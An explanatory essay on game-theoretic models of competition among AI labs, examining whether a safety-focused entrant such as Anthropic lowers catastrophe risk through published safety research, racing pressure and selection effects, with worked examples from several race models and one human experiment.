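# Safety research spillovers from a cautious lab in models of AI competition

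## What is the race-to-the-top claim, and what must a model of it contain?

A few companies, usually called labs, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers, including some who work at those companies, worry that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe if its developer cannot control how it behaves. Two fields of research are meant to lower that danger. Alignment researchers look for ways to train systems that do what their developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a system. Both fields need money, staff and computing power that a lab could otherwise use to get ahead.

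Suppose people who worry about this danger start their own lab. They can publish their alignment and interpretability research, and rivals can use it to make their systems safer. But the new lab is also another competitor, and the others may hurry because of it. Whether the danger goes up or down depends on which effect is larger, and there are formal models of competition that bear on each.

The best-known case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several colleagues left OpenAI to found it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gives the company's early reasoning, argues that good safety research needs frontier models, the most capable of the day. It says that some of the worst problems may arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. So the lab has to build such models, and it can then "find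 and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems".

Anthropic describes three scenarios for how hard AI safety might be, and argues that spreading safe methods matters most in the middle one, where catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. If safety turns out to be easy, the company's efforts matter much less, because catastrophic failures are unlikely anyway. If safety is close to impossible, the company can help by gathering evidence of that and raising the alarm. Anthropic also concedes that frontier research might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and calls the decision to do it a difficult trade-off.

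The phrase "race to the top" does not appear in that statement, but Amodei has used it often. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he called it Anthropic's theory of change, in which the company tries to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". In a July 2025 interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he contrasted it with a race to the bottom, where everyone releases products as fast as possible. He said that everyone loses in a race to the bottom and everyone wins in a race to the top, no matter who comes first.

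The claim does not require Anthropic to win, and Amodei was emphatic about this. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that when the interviewer suggested Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and wants to control the industry, he called that an "outrageous lie". But he also said that it helps to be "a powerful commercial competitor", which complicates the claim. A lab influences its rivals because it is strong enough for them to notice, and that strength may also make them hurry.

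### Four channels, and the one that concerns research

A safety-minded lab could lead its rivals to adopt safer practices through at least four channels, and statements of the claim tend to conflate them.

- **Published research.** The lab releases a method or a finding, and rivals use it. Amodei told his interviewer in 2025 that Anthropic releases all its safety work openly because it is a public good.
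- **Copied policies.** Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a commitment to take stricter security and deployment measures as its models reach set levels of risk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that the other companies followed within months. He has also explained how he thinks this worked: people inside those companies already wanted such a policy, and could now tell their leaders that a competitor had one. (*Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months.)
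- **Customers who demand safety.** Anthropic lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, and adds that "the market agrees". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported in December 2025 that the emphasis on safety was helping the company to win large business customers. If so, rivals have a commercial reason to match it. Job applicants can exert the same pressure.
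- **Regulation.** A lab can try out a practice that governments later make compulsory, and can lobby for rules. Amodei has described the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates sought at first as ones that would keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction later.

One episode can involve several of these. Amodei's favourite example is interpretability. Anthropic worked on it for three or four years without any commercial use for it, and published the work along the way. Other companies then set up interpretability teams. He thinks some found the work inspiring, and some did not want to look less responsible than Anthropic or lose recruits to it. Only part of this account involves research results making another company's safety work easier.

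In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, distinguishes more sharply between two strategies. One is to develop measures that reduce risk and make them so cheap that other companies are likely to adopt them. The other is the "race to the top", which puts pressure on rivals to compete at being responsible. The distinction matters for modelling because pressure from customers, recruits or regulators changes what a rival wants to do or has to do. Published research can influence a rival even if its motives stay the same, because it makes safety measures cheaper. The rest of the discussion concerns published research.

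### Why published safety research is nearly a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else and nobody can keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is a standard example.

A published safety method is fully non-rival, since a sixth lab can train its models with it after five others have, and it works just as well for all of them. It is also largely non-excludable, because a lab that has put a paper on the internet cannot choose who reads it. For example, Anthropic published an alignment method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a model uses them to criticise and correct its own answers. This produces training material that human reviewers would otherwise have to write. A rival can do the same with its own principles and its own model, without access to Claude or permission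 from Anthropic.

Published safety research is nearly a public good, but not entirely. A paper is easy to copy, but the skill needed to make its method work on a different model may not be, and some methods need computing power that only a few labs have. The lab that did the research also keeps some private benefit. Amodei said that interpretability work sometimes brings commercial advantages, even though Anthropic lets others copy it. And as with other public goods, everyone would like somebody else to pay for the research.

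### The parts of a race model

A race model is a game in which labs choose how much to spend on speed and how much on safety while competing for a prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the approach to models of patent races from the late 1970s and 1980s. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a version with most of the parts needed here.

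In their model each lab buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. "Speed" is a fair name for performance in this setting, since a lab with more of it is more likely to come first. Write p for a lab's speed and s for its safety, and Xₚ and Xₛ for the computing power it spends on each. Then

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α / p^θ

In the first line, spending more on speed produces more speed, at a rate determined by B and β. In the second, A measures how productive safety spending is, and α how well safety scales with that spending. If θ is above zero, the term p^θ makes safety harder to achieve as the system gets stronger. The odds that the lab does not cause a disaster are s, so the corresponding probability is s / (1 + s). A lab with s = 9 has a 90% probability of being safe. If θ is 1 and this lab doubles its speed while spending the same on safety, s falls to 4.5 and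 the probability to about 82%.

That loss is one form of the **safety tax**, the performance or money a lab gives up to make its system safe. Jensen and colleagues take the term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and use θ for the size of the tax. It can be close to zero, or even negative, when a product sells only if it is safe, and they give self-driving cars as an example. Karnofsky in effect hopes that Anthropic will shrink the tax for everyone. He compares this to solar power, which could compete with coal on its own merits after heavy early spending on research.

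Next comes the **contest rule**, which settles who wins. A lab's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the speed of all the labs together:

qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

If two labs each have a speed of 10, each wins half the time. If one raises its speed to 15, its chance rises to 60%, but the slower lab can still win. In an influential earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, the competitor with the highest score always wins. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide the race when two labs are nearly tied. Conclusions about how much safety labs will sacrifice for speed may depend on which rule the modeller picked.

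In Jensen and colleagues' model, the winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if no disaster happens. If one does, every lab loses d, which can differ between labs. Labs pay for their computing power whether or not a disaster happens. A lab that spends more on speed has a better chance at the prize but, if θ is above zero, also accepts a higher chance of disaster. Each lab considers only its own loss from a disaster, so if the harm to everyone else is much greater, it will take risks that the rest of the world would refuse.

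What each lab should do depends on what the others do, so the model needs a rule for predicting what they will all choose. The usual one is **Nash equilibrium**, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. To find one, the modeler works out each lab's best split between speed and safety, taking its rivals' spending as given, and looks for a set of best splits that are consistent with each other. Jensen and colleagues had to search for equilibria by computer because their equations have no simple solution.

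In equilibrium, all the labs might prefer a slower race even though none would gain by slowing down alone. Karnofsky thinks this describes AI poorly, because many of the people racing don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and don't want to slow down. A race model can allow for this by giving some labs a low d, or by having them believe that safety is easier to achieve than it really is (a high A, in the notation above). A **cautious lab** is then one that chooses more safety and less speed than its rivals would in its place.

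Finally, a model must specify which labs can cause a catastrophe. Under **winner-only risk**, only the lab that wins the race can cause one. The chance of a safe outcome is then the average of the labs' individual chances of being safe, weighted by how likely each is to win. Under **any-lab risk**, every lab can cause one, whether or not it wins, so the outcome is safe only if all the labs are. Jensen and colleagues treat the labs' risks as independent, so their individual chances of being safe multiply. If two labs each have a 90% chance of being safe, the risk of catastrophe is 10% under winner-only risk and 19% under any-lab risk.

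The better assumption depends on the danger being modeled. Winner-only risk seems about right if the first lab to build a decisive system ends the competition, but any-lab risk is closer if several labs will run dangerous systems at the same time and any of them could get out of control.

### What happens when a cautious lab joins

Jensen and colleagues fix the number of labs, so none can enter or leave, though they mention entry as a worthwhile extension. To see how a cautious entrant affects the incumbents, the labs already in the race, we have to add some accounting of our own. It helps to imagine the entrant arriving in stages.

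In an illustrative example, an entrant joins two incumbents, who carry on exactly as before. The incumbents each have a speed of 10 and a 90% chance of being safe, while the entrant has a speed of 5 and a 95% chance of being safe. The entrant wins 20% of the time and each incumbent 40%. Under winner-only risk, the danger falls from 10% to 9% through the **selection effect**, in which a safer lab sometimes wins in place of a less safe one. Under any-lab risk, the entrant only adds another source of danger, because a lab can cause harm even if it loses the race, and the total rises from 19% to about 23%.

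Each incumbent's chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 40%, and it may react by spending more on speed and less on safety to regain some of that chance. **Racing pressure** is the extra speed that a competitor induces in the others, together with the safety they give up for it. The details of the model determine how strong this pressure is and whether incumbents always react by speeding up.

Finally, the entrant publishes its research, which lowers the rivals' cost of safety. This fall in cost is the **safety spillover**. In the equations it could appear as a higher A, if each unit of spending now buys more safety, or as a lower θ, if greater capability now adds less to the difficulty of making a system safe. The labs will then choose again between speed and safety, so the effect on risk may differ from what it would have been if they had kept their old plans.

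Putting the stages together gives:

change in risk = selection effect + effect of racing pressure + effect of the safety spillover

Under any-lab risk, the danger from the entrant's own system replaces the selection effect. The sum is exact because each stage begins where the previous one ended, but the size of each term can depend on the order of the stages. The last term should exclude any research that someone else would have done and published without the entrant.

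## How much danger does one more competitor add?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that many later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, which they expect to be so powerful that coming second is worth much less. Each team has a capability, c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum of μ. Each then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems cannot cause one, so this is a model of winner-only risk.

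The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. So a team does not care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them have settled on the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a sliver, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI is now riskier by ε. This only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

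s = μ / (en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety and the risk is zero. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

In this formula, the number of teams affects only the downside of cutting safety. Giving up a little safety improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, the team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own system.

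More teams also raise the risk when every team knows the others' capabilities, but for a different reason. The most capable team now wins for certain, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. As more teams join, Δ tends to shrink, which lowers this limit. With μ and e at 1 again, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

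An extra team can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then be careful because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams take most of the risks. An extra team makes the others cut more safety at any given capability, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. When capability counts for a lot (a high μ), the second effect can be larger. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ at 5, it lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. In this example, extra teams help only when the risk with two teams is already about 5% or lower.

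Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the best use of this result was to encourage groups to merge, and that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations. Anthropic's founders instead split a team when they left OpenAI.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Teams in that model have no budgets, but the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) do. These firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As in Jensen and colleagues' model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI.

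If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom once it arrives. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that firms become riskier as they "try to outpace one another".

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms still race. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of going well, which is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and a 60% chance of doom, which is worth −1 to every firm. The expected value of winning is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, compared with −0.6 if a rival wins. A firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the one. Dziuda similarly explained that a catastrophe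 affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

People who start a lab because they are worried about AI can reason this way too. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a new lab won't change how its rivals race. If the new lab makes them hurry, their race will be worse than the one it compared itself with.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. So if a new entrant pushes the market past the critical size, a subsidy that would have reduced the risk could increase it.

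*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about racing at a loss, using a separate model that treats AGI as an investment each competitor can make now or later. In the model's "suicide region", competitors deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Everyone suffers the loss no matter who caused it, so no competitor has a reason to hold back alone. Well-designed private liability does deter unsafe deployment in the model.

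### How a racing lab decides whether to wait

Neither result quantifies the risk that the next lab adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives numbers, but they depend on a scenario that nobody can check yet.

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes its AI stronger. Each month that a strong AI is in use adds danger, and so does training a stronger one, because nobody knows what it will be like. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability, but it spends more months at that level.

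Whether delay is worth it depends on V, the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard. Total hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. In the calibrated model, V is higher when labs are going faster.

Suppose there are N identical labs and each accounts for 1/N of the danger. One of them thinks about arriving a month sooner.

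- **What it costs.** The extra hazard is V/N, because only this lab speeds up.
- **What it gains from not waiting.** Money now is worth more than money later. This is worth r a month, the discount rate.
- **What it gains in the contest.** Its odds of winning the commercial prize improve, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

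V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least as much as the right-hand side. In the first term, r becomes Nr because a lab counts only its own part of the danger but gets the whole benefit of arriving early. The second term reflects the gain from taking the prize from rivals. κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and N − 1 is the number of rivals who could lose the prize to that lab.

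With three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or roughly 8.3% a month. If the labs agreed on a common pace, no lab could gain by getting ahead and each would count all of the danger, so the hurdle would be r, or 0.25%. The common pace would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

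Adding a lab raises both terms, because each lab now counts a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. The newcomer also brings some value that does not depend on the contest, which lowers π a little, but not enough to offset these increases.

| Racing labs | Hurdle (a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
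| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In this calibration, the third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, because the labs, with 5% reserved for safety, are already spending as much as they can on capability research. An entrant adds the most risk here when the incumbents can still speed up.

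The row for three labs is an input, and only the other rows are predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and κ is the value that makes three labs choose to spend 50% on capability research. The predictions depend heavily on that fit. If the contest were half as sensitive to speed, three labs would spend 8% on capability research and the risk would be 49%, a bigger drop than removing a lab would produce. Starting from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75% lowers the three-lab hurdle to 1.7%. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs choose 50%.

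#### When each lab brings its own danger

The table also assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so three labs carry a third of it each and four carry a quarter. This is a good way to isolate racing pressure, but it leaves out the danger that a real entrant's own models may add.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* therefore also considers a fixed hazard for each lab. Each lab then counts the same amount of its own danger no matter how many rivals it has, and only the contest term changes. With the numbers above, that term is largest with three labs. The hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so a fourth lab makes the others slightly less eager to race.

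A fourth lab still raises total risk because it is another source of danger. If all four labs kept spending 50% on capability research, the total hazard would rise by a third and the chance of catastrophe would go from 75% to 84%. The labs would slow down somewhat, so the increase would be smaller, but in the calibrated cases each lab from the first to the fifth adds risk. This result comes from one set of numbers and is not a general proof.

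Another assumption is that a new lab brings its own computing power and takes none from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that all firms share a fixed pool. A real entrant probably does some of each, attracting new investors but also hiring staff and buying chips that its rivals wanted. More firms mean more danger under both assumptions, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on this choice.

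### Could two competitors be the worst case?

Polborn (2025) argues in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that they could. He also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions rather than from two rival camps.

In his earlier model, each competitor decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a competitor stronger in the contest, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The contest rule is the one from the last section, except that each competitor's strength is first raised to a power, α. The higher α is, the more a small advantage counts.

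A competitor that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to that level without adding any risk, so they all end up at the same level. With many rivals, a competitor gains less by loosening further, because a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins. The main downside stays the same because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", no matter how many others die.

If each competitor values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, his formula with α at 3 gives a risk of 6.7% for two competitors, 6.1% for three and 4.5% for five. With α at 30, the risks are 42%, 39% and 32%. A single developer would choose a lower risk than any of these, so the first rival raises the risk and later ones reduce it slightly.

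Armstrong and colleagues got the opposite result because they made the opposite assumptions about what a team gains and risks by cutting safety. When their teams know nothing about capabilities, cutting safety improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the expected harm falls as rivals are added, because the team's own recklessness matters only if it wins, and it is less likely to win. In Polborn's model, adding rivals reduces the gain but leaves most of the expected harm. A crucial question about real labs, then, is whether people deciding to cut safety believe that doing so matters only if their lab wins, or that it could kill them whoever wins.

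I would not lean too heavily on the optimistic result, though, for a few reasons.

In Polborn's model, all competitors face the same threshold, so five labs at the same level are either all safe or all dangerous, and the fifth adds no further chance of disaster. If risks were independent, as in Jensen and colleagues' version of any-lab risk, two labs with a 6.7% risk each would have a combined risk of about 13%, while five with 4.5% each would have about 21%. This calculation holds the labs' choices fixed. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, since labs use similar methods but make their own mistakes.

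Second, the result applies to the best equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too, because a competitor that becomes careful on its own falls behind without making anybody safer.

The level of restriction depends on the competitor that most wants to win. Adding a competitor reduces the danger only if the newcomer is no more eager to win than the most eager incumbent, and if that incumbent values winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe.

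In all of these models, going from one developer to two is dangerous. The models differ on the effect of adding more competitors after that, which is the effect that matters for a lab joining an existing race, because it would be at least the third competitor.

### Decisive races and careless losers

The danger of a race depends on more than the number of competitors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept that number at two and varied other things. Their competitors are states, but much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each has a capability, and safety subtracts from its performance. The main difference is that the better performer is not certain to win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. At zero, each state is equally likely to win, and as decisiveness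 grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a slight lead is enough to win. This gives states a strong reason to cut safety, whereas they gain little by cutting it if luck largely settles the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues warned that teams can become more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this is true mainly in very decisive races. In less decisive ones, public information is safer than private information, because states that discover a large gap in their capabilities compete less.

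They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the American government spent far more on the project and its scientists concealed their work. If AI follows the same pattern, labs may become less willing to publish just as the race becomes most dangerous.

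In the basic model, only the winner's safety counts. In an extension, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, and the more weight the loser has, the less safety both states choose, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets less of the benefit. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, moving from counting only the winner's safety to weighting both equally cuts the chosen level of safety by 45%, provided that both states were already short of full safety. So any-lab risk may make each lab less careful as well as adding sources of danger.

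These results suggest that a new entrant matters more in a race where small leads are decisive and where labs that fall behind can still cause harm. They do not show the effect of entry directly, because Emery-Xu and colleagues take entry as given.

### When competitors release too early, or too late

So far, speed has meant faster development, but a lab can also hurry by releasing a finished system before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this choice with two firms and two periods in *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics. Each firm can deploy its system at once, or spend the first period testing it and decide afterwards whether to deploy it. Early deployment reveals whether the system is safe, but it risks a catastrophe, and the firm bears only part of the damage. A firm that deploys first also gets a larger share of the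 market.

Competition can make two firms both deploy early even when waiting would maximise their joint profit. This is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large and when the two technologies are similar, so that if one is safe the other probably is too. Similarity matters because an early lead is worth most against a rival whose product also works. Sometimes each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

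But competition can also delay deployment. If the technologies are similar and testing is not very informative, each firm would like the other to go first and find out whether the technologies are safe. One or both may then wait even though early deployment would be better for them jointly. For a given first-mover advantage, as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little. Once that chance is high enough, neither deploys early, with or without competition.

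This usefully corrects the idea that a rival always makes a lab hurry, but it applies better to some dangers than others. The firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. That might work for a faulty product, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

### What people do when they fall behind

All of this is theory, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player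 ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied shared it.

Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses was supported. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

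The clearest result was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis without players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

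These results are hard to generalise to AI companies. The participants were individuals playing a short game, without boards, regulators or reputations to consider. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so the experiment did not include a shared catastrophe. The rules also favoured Unsafe quite strongly, since each player earned 2 units a round when both chose Unsafe and only 1 when both chose Safe. Every player always had one rival, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, let alone how much a third player would have added.

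A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), includes a version of the game for more than two companies. It also compares people with frontier language models, which tend towards more extreme strategies. In this study too, a company's setback wipes out only its own earnings.

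## Does it help if the new competitor is more cautious?

Most of the newcomers in the last section behaved like everybody else, and they usually made the race more dangerous. People who start a lab because they are afraid of AI intend to behave differently. Suppose for now that they publish nothing and differ only in being more cautious, so they go more slowly than their rivals would in their place or spend more on safety. Their own system should then be less likely to cause a disaster. Their rivals might also become more careful in response, which is usually what people mean by hoping for a race to the top.

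### What a race to the top means in a model

A lab's **best response** is the choice that serves it best, given what its rivals are doing. If the cautious lab chooses safety level s₁, a rival's best response is some safety level b(s₁). There is a race to the top if b rises when s₁ rises, and economists then call the labs' safety choices strategic complements. If b falls when s₁ rises, the choices are strategic substitutes, and the rival responds to the cautious lab's extra safety by cutting its own.

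If labs' levels of caution are complements, a rival will become more or less careful as another lab does, so a race to the top and a race to the bottom depend on the same condition. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment roughly followed this pattern and tended to match their opponent's last move.

This definition compares a careful lab with a less careful version of the same lab, but a founder has to compare a careful lab with no new lab. A careful entrant could leave its rivals safer than a reckless entrant would, but less safe than they were before it entered.

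### Why a lab would respond to a safer rival

Jensen and colleagues did not set out to look for a race to the top, but their payoffs show when a lab would have a reason to take part in one. Their labs split computing power between speed and safety, as described earlier. Under any-lab risk, a lab's expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Here σ is the probability that no lab causes a disaster, q is the lab's chance of winning, d is what it loses in a disaster, and r is the price of a unit of computing power (in the last section, r was the discount rate). Under winner-only risk, the chance of a disaster depends on who wins, so the payoff changes slightly.

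The winner-only case is the easier one to follow. Suppose there are two labs, with chances σ₁ and σ₂ of being safe. Leaving aside what it has spent, the first lab expects σ₁ − (1 − σ₁)d if it wins. If it loses, it expects −(1 − σ₂)d, because its rival's system could still cause a disaster. The difference is what winning is worth to it:

σ₁ + d(σ₁ − σ₂)

If d is 2 and both labs have a 90% chance of being safe, winning is worth 0.9. If the rival improves to 95%, winning is worth only 0.8, because losing is less bad, and the first lab has less reason to hurry. If the rival drops to 80%, winning is worth 1.1. A lab that doesn't mind disasters (d = 0) would not react in either case, so a safer rival does the least to slow the labs that most need to be careful.

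This gives the first lab a reason to slow down, but it doesn't necessarily make that lab's system safer. A lab that slows down is less likely to win, so it has less to gain from making its system safe.

Under any-lab risk, a safer rival makes the prize more likely to survive, so the first lab gets a higher return on its spending on both speed and safety. If the rival's speed stays the same, the increase in its safety is mathematically equivalent to a cut in the price of computing power. For example, raising the rival's chance of being safe from 80% to 90% has the same effect as an 11% price cut.

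Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power makes identical labs safer only if θ, the size of the safety tax, is below α/β. A lab with cheaper computing power buys more speed as well as more safety, and the extra speed makes safety harder to achieve. If a lab doubles its spending on both, its odds of being safe change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, those odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. The result is only a rough guide to how one lab would respond to another, because in it the price changes for every lab at once. But it suggests that under any-lab risk, a race to the top is more plausible when stronger systems are not much harder to make safe.

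### Why helping the more careful lab can backfire

New labs cannot enter the market in this model. The closest thing to entry is a subsidy that lowers the price of computing power for one existing lab. This makes the lab a stronger competitor, much as funding from investors does for a young lab.

Jensen and colleagues worked out the effects by computer. Their program starts with a guess at what each lab spends, then repeatedly finds each lab's best response to the others' last choices until the choices stop changing. The final choices are a Nash equilibrium, but the process isn't guaranteed to settle. They tested each claim on many combinations of parameters and kept it if it held every time, so the claims are patterns across many examples rather than theorems.

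A large enough subsidy to a single lab makes the chance of disaster as small as you like. Its rivals can barely compete, so it can stop worrying about speed and spend its cheap computing power on safety. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy raises the chance of disaster, because it makes the lab a stronger rival without making it dominant. The result also assumes that labs care about winning and get nothing extra from having advanced AI sooner. A cautious lab that grows from nothing would have to pass through this dangerous stage, and the race-to-the-top claim doesn't require it to become dominant.

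The gap between labs matters in a similar way when one lab is better at turning computing power into speed. If the safety tax is fairly high, helping that lab is safer than helping the one behind, because a bigger lead eases the pressure on the leader. If the safety tax is low and there is any-lab risk, helping the one behind is safer. So if θ is high, a newcomer that catches up with the leaders may do harm simply by being close to them.

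What if the subsidised lab is more careful than its rival? Jensen and colleagues tried two meanings of "careful", and got different answers.

In the main version of the model, a careful lab is one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. The true value of A, the productivity of safety spending, is 10. The realistic lab knows this, while the overconfident lab believes A is higher and so thinks it can be safe without much effort. Either lab can receive a subsidy that halves its price. Under winner-only risk, if the overconfident lab's belief is far enough from the truth, subsidising the realistic lab is always safer than subsidising the overconfident one. When their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the overconfident lab can be safer, and subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more careful often increases the danger compared with giving no subsidy.

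Under any-lab risk, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that a more cautious competitor helps, because a very careless lab is still dangerous after it has lost the race.

An appendix instead defines a careful lab as one that expects to lose more from a disaster, so it has a higher d. This is probably closer to what people mean by a lab that takes the risks seriously. But for many parameter values, it is safer to subsidise the less worried lab. In one example, both labs can cause a disaster and the careful lab's d is twice its rival's, yet subsidising the less worried lab is safer at every level of θ shown. When safety spending is made ten times as productive and speed spending half as productive, subsidising the careful lab is safer at high θ.

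Subsidizing the less cautious lab can be better than subsidizing the cautious one, because the two react differently to being behind. If the cautious lab gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious lab may not be able to make up for that with its own spending. If the less cautious lab gets the subsidy, it is under less pressure and can be safer, while the cautious lab won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

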